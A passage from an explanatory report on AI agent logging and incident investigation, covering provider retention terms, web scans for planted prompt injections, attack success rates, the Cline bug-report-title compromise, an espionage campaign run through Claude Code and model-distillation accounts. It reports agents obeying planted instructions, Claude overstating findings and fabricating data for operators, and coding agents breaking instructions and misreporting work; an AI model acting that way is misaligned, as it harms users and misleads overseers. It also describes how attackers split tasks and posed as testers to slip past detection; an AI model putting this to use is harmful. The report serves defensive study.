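| Zero data retention | For eligible customers | For approved customers, on some services | On Google's cloud platform, under certain conditions |

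Providers may keep flagged content much longer. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI may keep content for more than 30 days if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. It doesn't give a fixed maximum.

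Consumers get different terms. Anthropic's consumer users can turn off training on their chats and coding sessions. Those who leave it on agree to let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. According to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out*, Anthropic may train on conversations it has flagged for safety reasons even after the user opts out. Google's 2025 terms allowed it to train on prompts from the free version of its API and to have people read them. It could also keep Gemini app chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them.

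### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for it, but it prevents the provider from comparing one request with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which may look harmless by itself, in the hope that one will work.

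For this reason, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention for older ones. Many customers objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that Anthropic discussed the policy with more than 100 businesses. In September Anthropic said that eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system was ready, which would store the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's support page on these models still gives 30 days as the default minimum, so customers need to check which terms apply to them.

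OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. They cannot read the text unless the customer shares it, so the customer has to do most of the investigating.

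"Zero" has several exceptions in OpenAI's terms:

- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them.
- After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models from a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it.
- Its hosted service for agents is not eligible. OpenAI stores an agent's working data there until someone deletes it. A customer can avoid this by running the agent itself and calling a model through an eligible service.
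- An agent may send data to outside tools, and the companies behind those tools have their own retention rules.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A court can override all of these periods. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

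OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order required it to keep them indefinitely, even though the users had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or API customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI did not store. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June.

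OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and to continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers identified. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

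The chats kept under the order were not useful for finding attacks, because OpenAI stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team use them, solely to meet legal obligations.

The EU's AI Office now has a similar power. Under the 2026 amendments, it oversees most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order those providers to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act.

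### An attack discovered on day 60

Suppose the planted sentence in the invented session appears on the forum on day 1. Over the next 60 days, forty other sessions send data at an even rate to the same outside address. Nobody notices until day 60, when the provider learns the address and searches its logs.

| What the provider keeps | Sessions it can find | What it can learn about them |
|---|---|---|
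| Full logs for 30 days | 20 of 40 | What the agent read, what it sent and why |
| Full logs for six months | 40 of 40 | The same, and whether the attack began before day 1 |
| Nothing | 0 of 40 | Nothing, unless customers have their own logs |
| Reduced record for six months | 40 of 40 | Which accounts were affected, when, and the sequence of tool calls |

With 30-day retention, the provider cannot identify the customers whose keys were stolen in the first 30 days, so it can't tell them to cancel those keys. If the attacker had taken the sentence down on day 25 and the thefts had stopped, the provider would find no record of them. Longer retention for flagged content would not help, because no detector had flagged these sessions.

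Under zero retention, the provider can watch for the address from day 60, but it has to ask customers to search their own logs for earlier cases. Customer-controlled storage could allow an automated search if the customer has kept the data long enough. Group descriptions like Clio's would probably not help, since they leave out details such as the address.

As a compromise, the reduced record contains the time, the tool's name, the destination and a hash of the data for each tool call. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data, and identical data always gives the same hash. The only way to recover the data from a hash is to guess the data and check whether the hashes match. Including a secret key in the calculation makes such guessing much harder.

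In the invented session, the record would show that the agent fetched a page from the forum, opened a file and sent something to the outside address. If the file's hash matched the hash of the data sent, the provider would know that the whole file had left the machine, without storing the payment key. Claude Code's default export could not show this, because it includes no destination or hash.

An attacker could change a file's hash by altering a single character before sending it, or make the destination look ordinary by using a popular file-sharing site. Investigators could not search the record for the planted sentence, or tell from it whether the developer had asked for the upload. The software that creates the record also has to extract the destination from each shell command before discarding the text. It should keep only the site's name, because the rest of a web address can contain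 stolen data. If the record could be linked to a person, it would still count as personal data under the GDPR, so it would need a deletion date too.

An operator could keep full logs for 30 days and the reduced record for six months. On day 60, it would find all 40 sessions in the reduced record and could read the latest 20 in full. It could warn the customers behind the other 20, some of whom might still have transcripts on their own machines.

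## Two scans of the public web for planted instructions

The earlier examples assumed an invented rate of 100 attacks per million sessions. The real rate would depend on how many planted instructions agents encounter. In April 2026, two groups published scans of the public web for such instructions. They found that these were rare, usually crude and hardly ever meant to steal data. However, the scans covered only web pages, and agents read much more than that.

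### Google's search for known phrases

Both groups used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Most are static pages, including blogs, forums and their comments. The archive has little social media because its crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

Google first searched the snapshots for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its language model, Gemini, to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. Two-stage screening of logs works similarly.

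Gemini and the reviewers had to discard many matches. In Google's early experiments, most matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles, because anyone who explains prompt injection is likely to quote an example. A phrase search cannot distinguish a quotation from an instruction, and some detectors trained on made-up attacks have the same problem. A page can also contain both. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses many malicious prompts and opens with a real instruction telling AI agents not to follow any of those prompts.

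Most of the injections that remained were of these kinds:

- **Pranks:** Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives Google's example "Tweet like a bird".
- **Guidance:** some site owners ask AI assistants to add useful context to their summaries.
- **Promotion:** the text tells assistants to recommend one business over its rivals.
- **Deterrence:** the text tells agents to stay away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.
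- **Theft:** the text asks for private data.
- **Destruction:** the text tells an agent to delete all the files on its user's machine.

Google found only a few attempts at theft, and the example it published came from a website author running an experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. It also thought the file-deleting command was unlikely to work.

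Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the counts are small, a single website with many injections could explain the change.

Some attackers are more serious. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling AI reviewers to approve it, though the team knew of no deployed ad checker that such a trick had fooled. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for this type of attack by August 2026. Google's findings from the winter may therefore understate the current threat.

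### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The second scan, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), does give counts. It covered about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs (web addresses) on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). Running a trained detector on so many pages would have taken too much computation, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases instead. They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and known attacks, then made variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions".

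The search produced 27,860 matches. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and position on the page, then inspected examples from the groups and any doubtful cases. They checked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only described one. They confirmed 12,075 matches, or 43%, on 9,676 pages. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 285 had a confirmed one.

The researchers accepted matches in HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page) without further checks, because standard headers don't contain phrases like these. The assumption that these matches are planted instructions seems reasonable, but about 45% of the confirmed cases in the crawl depend on it.

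Targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, added 3,312 cases. That made 15,387 in all, in the following places.

| Where the instruction was | Cases | Could a visitor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 236 visible; 2,703 hidden, for example by colour or tiny text; the rest missing or unreachable when checked |
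| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | No |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | No |
| Page metadata, such as text for link previews | 221 | No |

Most of the instructions were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. The most common, a request for a list of random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The researchers also labelled each instruction with its apparent purpose, or with several.

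| Apparent aim | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil an AI system's output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | "Do not train on this content" |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in a form |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
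| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions to the model |

Site operators were responsible for 78% of the cases. Many seem to be trying to keep out software that copies their content, rather than to steal from an agent's user. Only four of the 15,387 cases were requests for secrets, like the planted sentence in the invented session.

### From a count to a frequency

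The crawl contained 12,075 confirmed injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or about 1.0 per 100,000. Some pages had several, so only about 0.8 per 100,000 pages had at least one. The first rate excludes the rest of the 15,387 cases because the researchers found those by looking for them elsewhere, and including them would inflate the rate to about 1.3.

The figure for this crawl is best read as a lower bound. A phrase search misses injections written in unfamiliar words, other languages, code or images. It also misses sites that show the planted text only to AI agents.

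If agents opened 50 randomly chosen pages in each session, about 400 sessions per million would include a page with a planted instruction, four times the number in the earlier examples. At most 0.4 sessions per million would include an injection that seeks secrets or hidden instructions, even if all ten pages with such text came from the crawl. The base rate of attacks in logs could therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand, depending on what the person searching them counts as an attack.

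How often an agent meets an injection depends on which sites it visits. The confirmed cases were on about one host in 87,000, with an average of 34 affected pages per host, so an agent that works on one of these sites may meet injections repeatedly while most agents meet none. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which agents probably visit more than most sites. Job boards and shopping sites, where people also send agents, had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. Many agents receive only a page's text, so they would not see an instruction in a header.

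Agents also read email, code and private documents, which a scan of the public web cannot measure. Rates elsewhere may be very different. In an extreme example, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classed 10% of 137,014 items on *Moltbook*, a social network for AI agents, as injections. The study defines injections broadly enough to include attempts to give an agent a new identity, which made up most of the injections in its first sample. The rate in that sample was almost nine percentage points higher because it included a burst of activity from a single agent.

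Planted text can last for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for archived copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection. But when they rechecked the instructions in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, they could no longer find 34% of them. An investigator who goes back to a page may also find nothing, and the agent's log could then be the only copy of the planted text.

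### How often models obeyed what the scan found

The researchers tested whether these injections work by choosing 100 different ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The model followed the planted instruction instead of its task in 81 of the 5,200 trials (1.6%).

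Models followed planted instructions most often when pages were in plain text, with a compliance rate of 3.9% across all models and 8.0% among the small ones. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Compliance was 1.1% for HTML and for snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. These rates are lower partly because many pages were too long for the models. About 20% of HTML trials and 26% of raw-response trials ended in an error.

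In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's log does not prove that the agent resisted. But the trials measured only what the models wrote, and none of the models had tools that could do damage.

### Success rates under deliberate attack

An attacker who has chosen a target can tailor text to it and keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

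Participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate rises to 12.8% if only the 67,634 attempts submitted for judging are counted, because participants could watch an attack fail and revise it before submitting it.

Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to one-step attacks, not a real-world frequency. That bound applies only to the study's scenarios, models and participants. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026), professional testers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against a newer model, Claude Opus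 4.8, when it used a browser without its usual safeguards. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts against one AI assistant failed, but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

### Why the two figures cannot be multiplied

The share of web pages that compromise an agent can't be estimated by multiplying one injection per 100,000 URLs by a 3.2% success rate, which would give about one page in 3 million. The text on those pages is not as effective as the competition's attacks, and agents don't read a random sample of the web. Most of the instructions on the web, if followed, wouldn't make an agent do anything that the competition would count as harmful.

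A proper estimate would treat each kind of material separately. If agents read *n* items of one kind, a share *p* of them contain a planted instruction, and a share *s* of those instructions succeed, the expected number of compromises from that kind is *n* × *p* × *s*. The total is the sum over all kinds. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

| What the agents read | Items | With a planted instruction | Share that succeed | Expected compromises |
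|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 900,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| Bug reports and comments on code projects | 100,000 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Multiplying the two published figures would predict 0.3 compromises for these million items, about six times too few. If nobody had attacked the code projects, the correct figure would be 0.009, and the prediction would be about 35 times too high. Attackers use their best attacks where they expect to gain from them, so the frequency of attacks and their success rate are not independent, and multiplying their averages doesn't reliably predict the number of compromises.

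### The missing rate for real sessions

A provider could avoid this problem by searching its own logs, but no provider, and no company that uses agents, appears to have published the share of real agent sessions that contained an injection.

The nearest figure comes from a security company's report, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Detections of longer malicious prompts made up close to 1% of the prompts the company observed in May 2026, after a roughly fivefold rise since March. Long prompts are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents or tool results, but users can write them too. Detections can also include false alarms, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1% of prompts even if there were no attacks. False alarms alone would not explain the rise unless the detector or the traffic changed.

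OpenAI has reported that its monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. These alerts concern the agents' behaviour rather than the text they read, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. None of the figures for planted text covers misuse by an agent's own user, who can type the request directly.

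### A compromise reconstructed from public records

Individual cases are better documented. Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based bot to handle bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The bot could run shell commands, and its prompt included the title of each report, so anyone with a GitHub account could give it instructions. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw, reporting it to Cline on 1 January 2026 and getting no answer for more than five weeks.

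On 28 January somebody else opened a bug report and used its title to instruct the bot to install a software package before starting work. The package contained the attacker's code. The attacker then apparently tampered with files that Cline's automated builds shared, and so obtained the keys for publishing new versions of the product.

Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within about half an hour, but it deleted the wrong publishing key and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), someone used that key to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it some eight hours later, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title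 Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan writes in Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (2026), that the release delivered no malicious code.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, worked out how the attack began. The bug report had disappeared from GitHub, but GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, had kept its original title. According to the archive, the attacker copied Cline's project at 3:39 UTC, opened the report at 3:51, and closed it about five minutes later under the new title "user error". The package named in the original title came from the attacker's copy, and its code downloaded and ran a script that Bargury could not recover.

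Khan had noticed strange failures in Cline's build logs between 31 January and 3 February. For security research, Khan had written and published a tool that tampers with shared build files, and the failures matched the traces it leaves. After the altered release, Cline confirmed to Khan that someone had used the exposed key.

These accounts do not include the bot's log, so one can only infer that the bot installed the package. The inference is strong because the bot ran automatically on new reports, and Claude had followed the instructions in a similar title every time Khan tested it on a copy of the project. Khan, writing before Bargury recovered the report, considered the bot the most obvious way in but could not be sure.

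An investigator with the bot's log could have checked this step directly, and Cline would have had 20 days between the bug report and the altered release to find it. Instead, Cline checked its published versions after Khan's disclosure and found nothing wrong, because the attacker had not yet used the key. Neither web scan would likely have caught the injection. It was in the title of a bug report for about five minutes, and it read like a routine setup step, with no phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Searching the bot's log for such phrases would have missed it too.

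## An espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

The attacker in the Cline case was an outsider, but an agent's own user can also be the attacker. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

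### From one alert to many accounts

The operators chose the targets, and software they had written split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. At a few points, a person reviewed Claude's findings and decided whether to go further.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, described the detection to Congress that December, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic runs several automated detectors, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams use to recognise malicious files. One of these systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity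 that Anthropic could confirm, and people began to investigate at once.

The investigation took another ten days. Graham testified that the group had created many accounts, which used separate copies of Claude for different parts of the attacks. He said it had hidden its location by sending its traffic through a network it controlled. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one can warn the operators that someone is watching, but waiting would have let the intrusions continue. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts or explained how finding one led it to others.

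The investigation ended at most about 24 days after the earliest confirmed activity, so a provider that kept logs for 30 days would still have had the logs of all the confirmed activity.

### What the published figures measure

Several of the figures are easy to misread. For example, CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* describes "at least 30" organisations as breached, but about 30 were targeted, and most of the attacks failed.

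| Figure | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | Organisations targeted | How far each attack got |
| "A handful" | Intrusions that Anthropic confirmed | The exact number and the victims' names |
| Within two weeks | Time from the first confirmed offensive activity to detection | Whether the group had started earlier |
| 80–90% | Claude's share of the hands-on work | Its share once the preparation is included |
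| Perhaps four to six | Important decisions by people in each attack | How often people stepped in for smaller reasons |
| Thousands | Requests at the peak, often several per second | The total for the campaign |

In a shorter summary of its report, Anthropic first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later. The difference is large. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour, and an ordinary company running several agents in parallel could make that many.

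The 80–90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person's share of the time would then be about 1% to 14%. This is somewhat below the 10–20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people, so Anthropic probably counts more than time as effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the software and that this was the hardest part of the operation, so counting that work would lower Claude's share.

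### Why single requests looked harmless

A security tester and a spy may both ask an agent to list the programs running on a server or to check whether a password works. Only the tester has the server owner's permission, and a log seldom contains proof of it.

The operators made the problem harder by giving each copy of Claude only a small part of the job, while their own software kept track of the whole attack. Reading a full session helps when one session contains the whole attack, as in the invented theft of the payment key, but in this campaign the reviewers had to compare sessions and accounts.

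Anthropic has described several signals visible at that level, some in this case and others in its later report on copied models. Each signal also has innocent explanations.

| Signal | In one session | Across linked accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A start and an end | The same working hours and days off, or traffic that rises and falls together | Colleagues in one office |
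| Volume | A busy afternoon | More requests than people could type, day after day | Automated software testing |
| Shared infrastructure | One network address and one payment method | Many accounts with the same ones | A company network and a company card |
| Repeated task structure | One ordinary job | The same instructions with a new target each time | A product that puts every customer's request into one template |

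The group's usage logs showed activity from about nine to six, with lunch breaks and nothing on weekends or a Chinese holiday. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because millions of people in the same time zone keep similar hours. Anthropic gave it weight because the hidden network and the choice of targets supported the same conclusion. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

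Linking accounts can reduce the number of cases that reviewers have to judge. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts run by genuine security testers and 20 run by one group of spies, all sending similar requests. A detector that flags these requests will flag all 1,020 accounts, of which about 2% are hostile. If the provider instead looks for sets of at least ten accounts with the same network and the same task structure, it might find the spies' accounts and those of four large security firms. Reviewers would then have five cases to judge instead of 1,020.

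They still have to work out which of the five is hostile, because a real security firm would produce every signal in the table. But the firm should be able to name its clients, who can confirm that they ordered the tests. The method also fails if the spies give each account its own network address, payment method and style of request. Grouping conversations by content, as Clio does, could still connect some of those accounts, but only if their tasks remained similar.

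### A claim of success in the log

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Investigators reading the logs also cannot assume that the agent's claims are true. If an agent reports that it has obtained an administrator's password, the password may work, it may have expired, or the agent may have made it up. The result of the login attempt is better evidence than the agent's summary of it, and the targeted organisation's own records are better still. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions but does not explain how.

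Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. If those teams did not use Claude, nothing they did would be in Anthropic's logs.

### What outside researchers could not check

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces of an attack, such as the network addresses it came from or fingerprints of the files it used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can search their own records for these traces to learn whether they were victims too.

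Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic had not named the attackers' tools or told defenders how to recognise an AI agent in their networks. The article contrasts this with a report published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, which did include indicators. Volexity had concluded from outside that a group it linked to China was using language models, based on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

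Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. The indicators would help those partners find related attacks, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's account. Graham's sworn testimony repeated the main findings but added no technical evidence that outsiders could test.

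Public indicators would have let a victim confirm an attack from a particular address, but not find out whether Claude or a person had directed it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. To tell the difference, they would need extracts from the logs, including Claude's failures. The speed of the requests is not enough, because ordinary scripts are fast too.

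Some of the other doubts are weaker. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time but not do the same for other users. But Anthropic's figure of 80–90% is the share of the work that Claude did. Anthropic has not published the share of requests that Claude refused, which could have been high.

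### Sixteen million exchanges to copy a model

Account-level evidence was even more important in a case from February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

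Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. These add up to about 16.6 million, consistent with the published total of "over 16 million". The exchanges came from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 690 per account, which would not be unusual for a developer who uses a coding agent every day.

The prompts also looked ordinary, with one typical example telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers through request metadata. It compared the timing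 of the MiniMax traffic with the company's public product plans, and saw nearly half of that traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Linking accounts can also wrongly implicate people who had no part in the copying. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. A shared network or payment method would link all of those customers to the campaign. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes.

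### Influence campaigns that reported to their bosses through ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. The cases are useful here because the operators described their results in ChatGPT.

The Russian operators used a supposed research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation and interfere in local politics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, explains that the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about staff pay, hiring and dismissals. From these reports, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre rather than just observing it. The centre's local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote most of its material themselves, so much of the operation took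 place outside ChatGPT.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

Claude exaggerated to its operators, and people have a reason to do the same when they report to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions one claim that a false story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI therefore looked for effects outside its logs. It found fact-checks and official denials, including one from Bolivia's government after the Russian group released a fake recording about cutting off water to La Paz. A denial is good evidence that a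 rumour spread, but it doesn't show how many people believed it. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact at 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one's at 4, while most campaigns it has tracked score 1 or 2.

### Why these reports give no base rate

Company threat reports cover only the operations that a company noticed, investigated and chose to publish, and they usually leave out the number of accounts it examined. For instance, Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but readers can't work out from that number what share of all its accounts are fraudulent.

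The cases a company catches may also differ from the ones it misses. Sustained activity exposed the espionage group, so a group that worked slowly and used Claude for only a tenth of its tasks would have had a better chance of avoiding detection. The published cases may therefore make AI-assisted spying look more automated than it usually is. Anthropic suggests the case probably also reflects how attackers use other companies' models, but it can see only the use of Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers often combine several platforms and sometimes several models, in which case no single company has the full record.

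Trends are just as hard to judge. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began to build earlier warning systems, so it might find more campaigns the next year even if the real number stayed the same. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each sustained attacks on multiple victims, and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The cases are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but not of how common they are. The activist's use of stolen API keys creates another gap in detection, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to an honest customer with a normal history.

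In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University similarly warned against reading too much into the influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in 2024, which were simple and mostly ineffective.

A provider could roughly estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing its findings with an independent list. Suppose its detectors find 12 campaigns in a year, victims and other companies report 10, and 4 campaigns are on both lists. The detectors caught 4 of the 10 that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 30 in total. The true number could well be higher, because operators who are good at avoiding a provider's detectors are probably also good at hiding from their victims.

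## Overstepping agents in 20,574 public coding sessions

Outsiders could not read the logs of the espionage campaign, so they had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. But some software developers publish their coding agents' logs on GitHub. Researchers searched 20,574 of these sessions for objections by developers to something the agent did. They found that agents often broke instructions or misreported their work but seldom caused lasting damage. The method finds only problems that the developer noticed, so it reveals little about attacks.

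### Where the logs came from

The tool SpecStory saves a developer's conversations with a coding agent as text files in the project's folder. A developer who publishes the whole folder on GitHub publishes the conversations too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, found these files by searching GitHub for the folder name that SpecStory uses. They discarded 3,512 duplicates, mostly developers' backups of their own chat histories.

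SWE-chat is a collection of sessions from developers who chose to log them publicly with Entire, an open-source tool that records an agent's work and links it to the resulting code. The collection grew from about 6,000 sessions in April 2026 to almost 18,000 in September (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). It includes what each tool returned, which SpecStory's files may leave out.

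### Interruptions, pushback and security flaws

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. A turn is one message from the developer and everything the agent does in response.

Neither figure measures misbehaviour. Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as pushback. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the developer stopped the agent after it finished a plan and before it changed any code, which is ordinary supervision. The pushback figure is also approximate, because the model that labelled the messages agreed with people about whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases.

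The researchers also checked the code for security flaws with Semgrep, a program that looks for known insecure patterns. They ran it on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had written at least 99% of the code, Semgrep found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

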